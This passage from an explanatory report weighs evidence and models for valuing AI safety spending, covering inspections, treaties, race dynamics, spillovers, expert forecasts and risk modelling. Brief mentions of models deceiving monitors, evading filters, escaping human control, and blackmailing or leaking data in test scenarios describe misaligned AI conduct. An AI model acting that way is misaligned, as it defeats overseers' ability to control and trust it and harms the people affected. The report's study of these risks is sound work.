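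The inspections were random, but the comparison group was not, because the researchers had no list of the eligible businesses that weren't inspected. They instead chose businesses of the same kind from the same region. For this reason, the US Department of Labor's review of the study, also titled *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, rates the study's causal evidence as moderate.

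The same three researchers then studied a federal programme that did use a lottery. It covered 13,251 of the most dangerous workplaces in the United States between 2001 and 2010. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, which supported the study, reports that being picked for inspection lowered serious injuries by 3% over the year of the inspection and the next three years. Inspectors reached only about 80% of the workplaces picked, so the effect of an inspection was about 4%, or 0.8 injuries. The result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07).

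The published paper, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), found a larger effect, with each inspection preventing 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction. Part of the difference is probably because inspectors later visited 24% of the comparison group, the workplaces that the lottery hadn't picked. A crude correction for this raises the 4% only to about 5%, so the longer period or other differences in method must explain the rest.

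Inspections look cheap even with the lower figure. Each one cost the agency about $3,400, which is $4,250 per serious injury prevented, or about $1,400 with the published estimate. Neither amount includes what employers spent on making their workplaces safer.

These studies measure the effect of enforcement, though, not of the standards themselves, because every workplace had to follow the same safety rules whether or not it was inspected. They are decent evidence that somebody should check whether companies comply, but they don't show how much the rules achieved.

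Similar evidence about AI would be hard to get. If 0.8 injuries is 4% of the total, the average workplace had about 20 serious injuries over the four years, or something like 250,000 across the whole study. Even with that many, the researchers couldn't quite rule out chance. There have been no AI catastrophes to count, and only a handful of companies train the most capable models. A regulator could easily inspect all of them, but that would leave no comparison group.

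Studies of AI standards could usefully count smaller events instead, such as successful jailbreaks or break-ins during tests. But a rule that halves the number of jailbreaks may have no effect on the chance that a model escapes human control.

### Aviation audits

Aviation looks like the best model for AI, since it has worldwide technical standards and an excellent safety record. In 1999, ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, began auditing how well its member states supervise air safety. Auditors ask hundreds of questions, and a country's score is the percentage of applicable questions it answers satisfactorily.

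ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* compares the number of fatal accidents with a projection that applies the lowest accident rate between 1975 and 1999 to the growing volume of air traffic. The actual number was well below the projection. But the comparison has no control group, and ICAO gives part of the credit to better technology and other safety measures, so accidents might have fallen just as much without the audits.

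An earlier ICAO report, quoted in the Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs*, found that audit scores correlate with accident rates. This is weak evidence that the audits reduce accidents, because a rich country can afford both newer aircraft and a well-staffed regulator.

The audit scores are better evidence of how countries respond. Across 159 countries, the average rose from 62% in 2014 to 69% in 2024. Scores for laws, regulations, institutions, staff qualifications and technical guidance rose by an average of 9.6 percentage points. Scores for licensing, surveillance and fixing known safety problems rose by only 3.7 points, and the score for fixing known problems rose by just 2. Countries apparently find it easier to write rules and set up agencies than to make airlines fix problems. An AI standard that auditors check mainly through documents could easily have the same result,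 with rules improving more than enforcement.

In repeat audits, the score rose in 50 cases, by an average of 21 points, and fell in 39, by an average of 15. ICAO interprets this as a positive effect of the programme, but countries may also have improved or declined for unrelated reasons.

Some countries also enforce ICAO standards themselves by restricting access to their markets. The United States requires airlines that fly there to come from countries that meet these standards, and the FAA's International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) program checks whether a country can supervise its airlines properly. A government that ignores a poor ICAO audit may take the problem more seriously if its national airline could lose access to the United States. The same approach could work for AI, because few developers would want to give up the American or European market.

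### Do treaties change anything?

Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) collected 224 studies of the effects of international treaties and combined the results of the 82 better ones. They found that treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects. The exceptions were treaties on trade and finance, and treaties with enforcement mechanisms.

Environmental treaties show why the effect of international standards is hard to measure. Under the Helsinki Protocol of 1985, European countries agreed to cut their sulphur emissions by 30%. The countries that joined did cut them substantially, but most would have reduced their emissions anyway. In a 2005 study, the political scientists Evan Ringquist and Tatiana Kostadinova took into account which countries had chosen to join and found that the treaty itself had no discernible effect.

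An evaluator of AI standards would face the same problem. If the most careful companies are the first to sign a code of practice, signatories will have fewer accidents than other companies even if the code does nothing.

The Montreal Protocol, which phased out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is the usual counterexample. It restricted trade in these chemicals with countries that didn't join, which gave them a reason to do so. That fits the finding about enforcement, but manufacturers also had substitutes available. Scientists could also measure the chemicals in the air, whereas no comparable instrument exists for detecting whether an AI model is dangerous.

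### How much risk is too much?

Engineers in other industries often work to a numerical limit, such as one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours for airliners. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) also cites the British nuclear industry. There, a member of the public's yearly risk of death from one plant is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

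Most estimates of the risk from AI are far above what the nuclear standard allows. Jones's baseline of a 1% chance of extinction over ten years gives each person about a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying per year, ten times the level the standard treats as unacceptable. A company at the AI Futures Project's limit of 1% a month would exceed that level more than a thousandfold, if the catastrophe killed everyone. The Project proposes its limit as an improvement on racing ahead, not as a level of risk that people would normally tolerate.

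Koessler and colleagues distinguish a risk threshold, which directly limits the probability and severity of harm, from two other kinds of limit that do so only indirectly. A compute threshold depends on how much computing power went into training a model. The AI Act uses one, at 10²⁵ operations, to decide which models need extra scrutiny. Training compute is easy to measure but is a very rough guide to danger. A capability threshold depends on what the model can do, for instance whether it can help a novice make a biological weapon.

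They recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds. Suppose a regulator will accept an increase of one percentage point a year in the chance of a biological attack. If ten groups try to make a weapon each year, and each has a 0.1% chance of success without AI, a model could raise each group's chance to about 0.2% without exceeding that limit. With 100 groups instead of ten, the permitted increase for each would be a tenth as large. In the ten-group case, testers could check whether people with the model's help complete the key laboratory steps more than twice as often as people without it. All these numbers are invented, and the real ones would be hard to find.

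There are still good reasons to set such a limit. A company that has named a number in advance will find it harder to persuade itself later that a profitable model is safe enough. The limit also makes companies act on their risk estimates, while leaving them free to find better safety measures as research advances. But whoever produces the estimate has an incentive to underestimate the risk. Someone also has to decide how to weigh the harms against the benefits, and Koessler and colleagues think regulators should ultimately do this.

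Their main reservation in 2024 was that estimates of AI risk were still too unreliable to be the sole basis for any decision. The companies' low scores for risk analysis at the end of 2025 suggest that this was still a problem.

### Rules before measurements

Nuclear engineers estimate a plant's accident risk by measuring how often pumps, valves and other parts fail and working out which combinations would cause a disaster. If a pump fails once in 1,000 demands and an independent backup fails equally often, both fail together once in a million demands. Engineers use this method because it would take about 30,000 accident-free years to show, just by running a plant, that its accident risk is below a limit of 1 in 10,000 per year.

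AI developers can't yet do the same calculation. They don't know how often a model trained to behave well will misbehave anyway, and the protections around it may not be independent. A model that can deceive its monitor may also be able to get around its filters. Critics therefore object that governments are writing rules before anyone can check whether companies meet them. If a law required companies to keep the risk below 1 in 10,000 today, they would report that figure without being able to show it was true.

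The objection is right about numerical limits but weaker against other rules. A regulator can check whether a company has reported an accident, published the number of trials behind a test result, or let in outside testers without knowing the probability of extinction. Such rules would also help produce the missing measurements. For example, Anthropic's review of its own test runs gave a rough figure for how often models broke into real systems, but the company began the review only after OpenAI disclosed an accident.

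Waiting for better methods also has a drawback, because standards take a long time to produce. The Commission needed three and a half years to get one harmonised standard, even though it covered quality management, a subject on which other industries have decades of experience. If governments begin work on standards for the most capable models only after researchers agree on how to measure the danger, the standards may arrive long after the models they were meant for.

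## Can these investments increase risk?

Estimates of how much a safety programme lowers the probability of catastrophe usually assume that everyone else behaves as before. But a developer may deploy a system sooner because it is safer, rivals may respond by speeding up, and the research may make AI more capable. Any of these can reduce the programme's benefit, and sometimes they can make the programme harmful overall.

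### Safer systems that arrive sooner

Risk compensation means taking more risk because a safety measure makes an activity safer or makes it seem safer. Binder's rule for when to deploy a dangerous system shows how this could happen with AI. If the deployment risk falls by a tenth each year and the background hazard of human extinction is 0.1% a year, humanity should wait until the deployment risk is about 1%. But a single government also fears threats short of human extinction. If it faces a 1% chance each year of being destroyed in a nuclear war, and thinks the system would protect it, then under the same rule it should deploy when the risk is about 9%.

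When the risk is between 1% and 9%, the government wants to deploy, although humanity would be better off if it waited. If the risk is 20% and researchers publish a technique that lowers it to 8%, the government deploys immediately instead of waiting about eight years.

That alone doesn't make the technique harmful. Without it, the government would have deployed after eight years anyway, at a risk of about 9%. The background hazard during the wait would have raised the total probability of extinction to 9.4%, which is worse than 8%. The technique does harm only if something better would have happened in those eight years, such as a binding agreement to wait until the risk was down to 1%. The total would then have been 3.8%.

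| The technique lowers the risk from 20% to | It does harm if the chance of an agreement was above |
|---|---|
| 8% | 25% |
| 5% | 78% |
| 3% | Never |

So the worrying techniques are those just good enough to persuade somebody to deploy. A binding agreement already in force removes the problem, because nobody could use such a technique as a reason to deploy early. Under such an agreement, the technique that lowers the risk to 8% would cut the total from 3.8% to 2.9%.

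Competition can raise the threshold much further. A company that considered losing to a rival as bad as its own destruction, and put the chance of losing at 10% a year, would deploy at a risk as high as 49%. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control. According to Lawfare, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, has already said that the military must accept the risks of imperfect alignment because moving too slowly is riskier, but he was discussing military AI in general, not a specific chance of extinction.

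### Are people less careful when the danger is lower?

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analyses the choices of 338 people who played an online game in pairs. Each player ran a company in a technological race. In every round they chose Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won a bonus worth £2.

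The winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the game. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by their group's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. The last column of the table is the product of the first two.

| Maximum risk | Unsafe choices | Chance of a setback for a typical winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0% | 6% |
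| 60% | 55.8% | 33% |
| 90% | 56.4% | 51% |

Players with a maximum risk of 10% chose Unsafe more often than players at 60%, but this offset only about 3% of the reduction in their chance of a setback. That chance was 6.4%, and it would have been 5.6% if they had behaved like the players at 60%.

This is weak evidence, however. Fernández Domingos and Han had registered a comparison between the 60% and 90% groups in advance, and it showed no difference. They added the 10% group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant in analyses that adjusted for nationality and other characteristics. The setback also hurt only the player who caused it, whereas most of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on other people. A company that ignores that harm has no reason to relax when it becomes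 less likely.

When people adjust their behaviour gradually, a reasonable correction for risk compensation might be a few percent of the estimated benefit. But a decision to deploy is all or nothing, so if a technique brings the risk just below the decision-maker's threshold, the correction can be larger than the estimated benefit.

### The original race model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) introduced the model that started most of the formal work on AI races. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise.

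A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team would have won one time in n anyway, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss are equal when s = μ/(en), so:

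risk of disaster = 1 − μ/(en)

The risk is zero if μ is at least en, where e is enmity and n is the number of teams. With μ and e both equal to 1, the risk is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If e falls to 0.5 and μ stays at 1, the risk is zero with two teams and 60% with five.

Safety research can help even in this bleak model. If researchers halve the speed that a team gives up for each unit of safety, the effect is the same as doubling μ. The risk then falls from 80% to 60% with five hostile teams, and from 50% to zero with two. The speed given up for safety is called the alignment tax. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that American and Chinese developers already keep this tax as low as they can to move faster. Developers can keep it low by skipping precautions, but research can lower it while those precautions stay in place.

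In the model, the risk with two hostile teams also rises from 50% to 67% if each team knows the other's capability, because a leader with a close rival has a strong reason to cut corners on safety. If this is right, governments could make a race more dangerous by publishing how capable each company's AI systems are.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. In its model, two firms can change speed at any time, and secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices. In the older model, teams choose their safety level once and can't respond to each other afterwards. AI companies release new systems every few months and watch one another closely, so Fudenberg and Koh's model seems the better guide on this point.

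### More firms and more money

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. If a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, they spend more of it on speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

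Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. If the number of firms is below a critical level, the extra resources also make AGI safer, and firms expect to gain from achieving it. Above that level, the extra resources make AGI more dangerous, and firms race even though they expect to lose from achieving it. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, explains that a firm that stayed out of the race would still suffer if a rival caused a catastrophe, so it may as well try to win.

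Subsidising computing power or research inside AI companies could therefore make AGI safer if there are few firms, but could make the race worse if there are many. Even a grant restricted to safety can free up a company's own money for faster development. The critical number of firms comes from the model, and nobody knows whether today's market is above or below it.

A credible promise to go slowly and spend more on safety can help, because rivals should then slow down as well. A publicly funded project that puts safety first could have the same effect. These results may also explain why AI executives call for regulation while investing billions in the race, since a rule that binds every firm eases some of the pressure on each. Just after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted the company's Jakub Pachocki, who believes that no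 company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer.

### How much does a race reduce the value of safety spending?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) adds three competing companies to the model of computing power and risk from the earlier discussion of safety research. The 75% figure for full speed is again a judgement Gan borrowed.

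| Situation | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Companies race and spend 5% of computing power on safety | 75% |
| Companies race and must spend 25% on safety | 53.6% |
| One rule limits every company's capability research | 4.1% |

Increasing the share spent on safety fivefold cuts cumulative risk by about 45%, so the spending is still useful in a race. But the common rule cuts the risk by about 97%. It lengthens the dangerous period from 18 months to 69, which gives safety knowledge much more time to accumulate.

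*Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes another way that speed hurts safety work. If companies replace their models twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each generation of AI for safety research before a more dangerous one arrives.

The 4.1% depends on several assumptions, including that safety research keeps working at the same rate for almost six years and that the danger then ends. Gan also doesn't prove that companies race. Gan assumes that they put half their computing power into capability research, then chooses the strength of competition that would make them do so. Impatience and indifference to rivals' losses would explain less than a tenth of the pressure to hurry, so competition for the prize has to explain the rest.

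In this model, one company slowing down alone achieves much less than the common rule, because its rivals slow down only partially. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, wouldn't slow the race. It commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed and no penalties. Gan expects the audits could still lower risk by increasing safety work.

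### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, argues that the AI race, though often described as a prisoner's dilemma, is not one if the risk of catastrophe is high enough. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side would do better by racing whatever the other did, even though both would prefer that neither raced.

Suppose winning the race is worth W, and a catastrophe costs each side D. If neither side builds superintelligent AI, both get zero. A side that builds it alone gains W if it keeps control, and loses D with probability q if it doesn't. Building alone is worse than a mutual pause when:

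q > W / (W + D)

If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, this threshold is 10%. Above it, each side prefers to do what it expects the other to do, whether that is pausing or racing. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. An agreement to pause can then hold without punishments if each side can verify that the other is complying.

By this argument, safety research can increase risk. Suppose the research lowers q from 15% to 5%. The game changes from a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, both sides build, and the risk is 5%. At 15%, they might have agreed to pause. If the chance of a pause was more than two in three, the research has increased the expected risk, at least for as long as the pause would have lasted.

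Fudenberg and Koh find a similar pattern. In their model, a safety threshold rises steadily as research and institutions improve, and both firms are in danger whenever the more advanced one is above it. The firms race when this danger is low, pace themselves when it is high, and may do either in between. Safety work can therefore have opposite effects depending on what it improves.

For example, suppose that a year of full-speed development by both firms raises each firm's profits by 4%, and that the threshold rises half as fast as full-speed development. Staying at the threshold is then more profitable than racing only if racing carries a hazard of at least 2% a year. A technique that cut this hazard from 3% to 1% would make racing the more profitable choice. Staying at the threshold carries no risk in the model, so if the firms switched from that to racing, the chance of disaster over the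 next 20 years would rise from zero to 18%. But a technique that made the threshold rise three-quarters as fast as full-speed development would lower the required hazard to 1%, making restraint easier to sustain.

Real decision-makers may see these incentives differently. One commenter on the essay pointed out that a leader who hopes to avoid dying of old age might value winning as much as they fear a catastrophe. The threshold would then be 50%, and the race would remain a prisoner's dilemma at most of the risk levels people discuss. A model from the think tank RAND also suggests that incentives will continue to favour faster development.

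Players in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment were more likely to choose Unsafe after a rival had done so, with odds about 2.4 times as high in the next round. In another analysis, which accounted for differences between pairs in their overall level of risk-taking, the effect was smaller and narrowly missed statistical significance.

The finding in their paper's title is less certain. Players who had fallen behind were more likely to choose Unsafe only in some situations, and in the simplest analysis that included race position, the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction. Every group also faced a rival, so the experiment can't show how people would have behaved without one.

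Accounting for competition probably lowers the estimated benefit of these investments. In Gan's model, safety spending still reduces risk in a race, though far less than a common rule would. In the stag hunt, if the two sides were otherwise likely to agree, the reduction can exceed the whole benefit, increasing risk overall. A binding limit on speed would reverse this, because safer systems could no longer lead either side to race.

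Liability could also help, though only with disasters short of extinction. If it doubled what a company lost in a disaster, the threshold in the example above would fall from 10% to about 5%, and restraint would make sense at lower levels of risk.

### Safety research that makes AI more capable

A capability spillover is an advance in what AI can do that comes from work meant to make it safer. The best-known dispute about spillovers is over reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give more answers like the preferred ones. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), all the leading companies use RLHF, and Anthropic's alignment team used it to make assistants both more helpful and less harmful.

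Critics of RLHF consider much of it to be capability work. People prefer intelligent assistants, so training a model to satisfy them makes it better at writing code and summarising documents, which businesses pay for. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that RLHF is commercially valuable regardless of any concern about catastrophe, but that it probably won't work on AI far more capable than the people judging it. If so, companies get the commercial benefit now, but the protection may fail for such systems, where it matters most.

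Defenders distinguish between what an AI can do and how easily people can direct it. A very capable model that misunderstands its instructions is dangerous, and somebody has to solve that problem. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, thought that arguments like these, on both sides, were a poor guide, so they measured how closely scores on safety tests follow general capability. They ranked chat models by their results on 12 capability tests and compared that ranking with the models' safety scores:

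| What the safety test measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics (ETHICS) | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81% |
| Giving answers people prefer (MT-Bench) | 79% |
| Avoiding social stereotypes (CrowS-Pairs) | 29% |
| Behaving ethically in text adventure games (MACHIAVELLI) | −50% |
| Not simply agreeing with the user (Sycophancy) | −67% |

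For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. A company could therefore raise its scores on the first three tests just by training a bigger model, then advertise the higher scores as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing.

These correlations show that some tests can't distinguish safety progress from capability progress, so a funder who relies on those tests will overestimate how much risk the research removes. The correlations don't show that safety research speeds up AI. The negative correlations in the last two rows are more worrying because they mean the more capable models behaved worse.

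Later studies of AI agents, which act on their own with tools, have found a looser connection. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared models' scores on two knowledge tests with their behaviour. Models with higher scores were better at completing customer service tasks (correlation 0.60). In a set of 21 models, those with higher scores were also more likely to blackmail people or leak information in fictional scenarios, but that relationship nearly disappeared in a larger set of 40. Resistance to jailbreaks was almost unrelated to the scores in the smaller set and moderately related in the larger one.

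Wang and colleagues also found that models from different developers differed in safety even when their knowledge scores were similar. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that a developer's choices matter. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how agents fail, reports that training aimed specifically at safety reduced vulnerability substantially more than greater capability alone would.

### What a spillover costs

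A spillover matters if it brings a dangerous system forward and so leaves less time for other safety work. Suppose a system would have a 20% deployment risk on its original date, and other research is lowering that risk by a tenth each year. A new alignment technique lowers the risk by a twentieth, from 20% to 19%, but also makes AI research faster:

| The technique brings deployment forward by | Risk at deployment | Share of the benefit lost |
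|---|---|---|
| No time | 19.0% | None |
| One week | 19.04% | 4% |
| One month | 19.2% | 17% |
| Six months | 20.0% | All of it |

No one has reliably estimated how many months RLHF or any other safety technique has saved capability researchers. Reducing the estimated benefit by a few percent to account for this speedup seems reasonable for research with no obvious commercial use. For a technique that makes products much better, the speedup could cancel the benefit.

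But usable systems also help safety research, because researchers can study them and use them as tools. Suppose this raises the yearly fall in risk from 10% to 12%. Over five years, the risk would then fall from 20% to 10.6% instead of 11.8%, so the system could arrive about ten months early with no added risk. If the spillover brings the system forward by less than that, it lowers the risk at deployment. The outcome depends on how much of the extra ability goes into safety work, and a company in a close race has little reason to use it that way.

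Alignment can also make AI more useful to dictators and terrorists, because a model that reliably follows its operator's instructions will follow theirs if they control it. *Position* (2026) warns about this but still opposes halting alignment research, because models that nobody can direct are dangerous too. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) treats the size of the effect as an open empirical question and suggests looking for methods that prevent an AI takeover without giving operators fine control over everything a model does.

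A funder can avoid some of these problems by choosing projects that companies have little commercial reason to pay for, such as ways to verify a slowdown or to catch a model sabotaging its work. These projects are less likely to speed up AI and less likely to happen without the grant, whereas companies would probably have paid for much of the work on RLHF themselves.

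## How can the value be estimated when the key numbers are unknown?

Most of the calculations so far depend on how much an investment changes the probability of catastrophe, which nobody has measured. Evaluators can ask experts to estimate that change, build it up from narrower estimates, or work out how large it would have to be for the investment to be worthwhile. They can also use decision rules that don't need exact probabilities.

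### Asking experts

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts. They asked how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000, and how AI and safeguards would change the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey, gives the median expert's answers in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*:

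| Condition | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a flu virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards are protections against jailbreaks and a legal requirement that synthetic DNA sellers screen their customers and orders. The median answers imply that the safeguards would remove about 90% of the risk that AI adds in the third row (0.85 of 0.95 percentage points). If such an epidemic killed just 100,000 people, they would save 850 lives a year on average, worth $8.5 billion at $10 million per life.

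Individual forecasts vary widely around the median. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, put a similar question to 77 other forecasters and superforecasters. The median was again 0.3%, but a quarter said 0.005% or less and a quarter said 1% or more, so even the middle half of the answers spans a factor of 200.

With a spread this wide, the method of combining answers matters. Suppose five forecasters, each equally likely to be right, say 0.005%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 5%. The median is 0.3%, but the average is about 1.3%, more than four times as high. The average is the correct figure for an expected value.

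Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts a much broader question about the probability of a catastrophe from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then answer again. They defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to society by late 2030. On average, the experts put the probability of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities at 21.5% if governments and companies continued as before, and at 12% if they made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risk. For misaligned AI, the experts estimated that such efforts would lower the probability by 8 points, to 9%.

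The survey doesn't estimate what safety spending achieves, because "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" are not a specific programme that a funder could pay for. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description short, and they acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different policies. The survey also gives no cost for the efforts, so nobody can use it to work out whether another billion dollars would be well spent.

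### How accurate are the forecasters?

Parry and colleagues could check some of their forecasts against a real experiment. Active Site, a nonprofit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks related to making a virus. Half of the comparison was a group with only the internet, and the other group could also use AI models from mid-2025:

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
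| Median virologist's forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster's forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Novices who completed the three main tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The difference between the two actual results was not statistically significant. Forecasters had expected AI to more than double the success rate, and the virologists, who know the most about this work, made the least accurate forecasts.

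In the 2025 survey, most participants expected AI to match the top virologists on the troubleshooting test only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. Forecasters therefore underestimated how soon AI would pass a difficult test but overestimated how much it would help a beginner in a laboratory. An evaluator can't correct both errors by shifting every forecast in the same direction. The experiment is also weak evidence of how much today's models would help, because they are far stronger than the ones it tested.

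After the forecasters learned the result, their median estimate for an epidemic fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their estimates also moved much closer together, but they had seen one another's forecasts by then, and agreement does not show that the estimates are accurate.

In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters took part in a tournament about threats to humanity, and 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The group's median was considerably more accurate than a typical member. But accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term risks, so a funder can't settle the dispute about extinction by relying on the forecasters with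 the best records.

Forecasts of rare events are hard to check. If the true risk of a major human-caused epidemic were 1% a year, the chance of ten years without one would be about 90%, compared with 99.95% if the risk were 0.005% a year. Ten such years would therefore barely help to decide between forecasters who disagree by a factor of 200.

### Which measures do experts favour?

For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues asked 76 experts about 27 measures, assuming that the law required each one and that companies carried it out well. The most popular measures included outside audits and risk assessments before a model's release, and reporting of safety incidents.

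Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar report nearly the opposite in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (2026). In their early 2025 survey for RAND, 24 American experts rated mandatory audits among the least promising of 11 kinds of policy. The experts rated voluntary standards and incentives to find and disclose risks highest, though they weren't very optimistic about any of the policies.

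The two results can be reconciled because Uuk and colleagues asked what would work if it happened, whereas the RAND survey also covered whether each policy was desirable and feasible. A funder deciding what to campaign for needs to know both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that mandatory audits would remove 10% of the risk but have a 10% chance of becoming law, and that a voluntary standard would remove 2% with an 80% chance of adoption. On average, the audits would then remove 1% of the risk and the standard would remove 1.6%. Neither survey provides such numbers, because experts rated the measures and didn't estimate how much each would lower the probability of a catastrophe.

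### Splitting a disaster into steps

People may find it easier to judge the parts of a disaster than the whole. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine kinds of cyberattack, such as phishing and ransomware. In each model, the expected damage per year is:

number of attackers × attempts by each per year × chance of success × damage per success

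They then split an attack into the steps it needs, such as getting into a network and taking control of more machines. An attack succeeds only if every step does, so its chance of success is the product of the steps' probabilities, each given that the previous step succeeded.

For example, suppose 100 groups each make ten attempts a year, each attempt has five steps with a 50% chance of success per step, and a successful attempt causes $1 million of damage. The chance that an attempt succeeds is 0.5⁵, or about 3%, and the expected damage is $31 million a year. If AI raises each number except the number of steps by just a fifth, to 120 groups, 12 attempts, 60% per step and $1.2 million, the expected damage more than quadruples to $134 million a year.

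Errors multiply in the same way. If an evaluator overestimates all eight numbers by a fifth, the result is more than four times too high. Suppose instead that each number is typically wrong by a factor of two. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the result is typically wrong by a factor of about seven. If they all go in the same direction, the result is wrong by a factor of 256.

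To estimate the effect of AI, Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts about one ransomware scenario. They used a language model to imitate experts for the other eight scenarios, and also ran it on the ransomware scenario to compare its estimates with the human ones. The human experts expected AI to increase the damage far more than the simulated experts did, in some cases by more than ten times as much.

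In two of the nine scenarios, AI appeared to lower the expected damage. The simulated experts thought that the AI tools of 2025 might mislead skilled attackers. That is possible, but the experts also tended to give narrower ranges than the baseline estimates, which by itself can lower an average. If an attack usually costs $1 million but costs $1 billion one time in 100, the average is about $11 million. An estimate that leaves out the rare case would be $1 million, which would look like a large improvement. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

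*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) models an epidemic caused by a lone attacker. Its six factors cover how many people could attempt an attack, how many would try and succeed, and how many people would die. Righetti estimates that if AI passed two thresholds for helping with such an attack and nobody added safeguards, the yearly risk would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. The 90% range for the 1.0% figure runs from 0.15% to 13%, so the risk might hardly change. Eleven reviewers made their own estimates with the same model, and their median was 0.6%.

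This agreement is reassuring about the inputs but not the model's structure, since everybody used the same six factors. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) notes that most current models treat their factors as independent, which is rarely justified. A model with ten factors has 45 pairs that might be related. For example, if one AI system makes attackers better at several steps, those steps will tend to succeed together.

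Jackson and colleagues also explain why the method works better for nuclear plants than for AI. Engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail, but nobody can do this for a system that people use for almost anything. The model's total leaves out the risk from any route to disaster that isn't on the list. This is a serious problem for loss of control, because there are no past cases that show the steps leading to it.

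A risk model can be useful even when its estimate of the expected damage is unreliable. If an attack needs five steps and a defence halves the chance of one of them, the expected damage also halves, whatever the other numbers are. An evaluator can therefore compare two defences without knowing how likely the attack is, provided attackers can't avoid the steps the defences target. To judge whether a defence is worth its cost, though, the evaluator needs an estimate of the damage itself.

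### Working backwards from the cost

Break-even analysis calculates how large an effect a programme must have to be worth its cost. Analysts then need only judge whether an effect of that size is plausible.

Suppose a US programme spends $10 billion a year for ten years, or $100 billion in total. If 340 million Americans are valued at $10 million each, the loss from everyone dying is $3,400 trillion. Ignoring discounting, the programme pays if it lowers the probability of that by:

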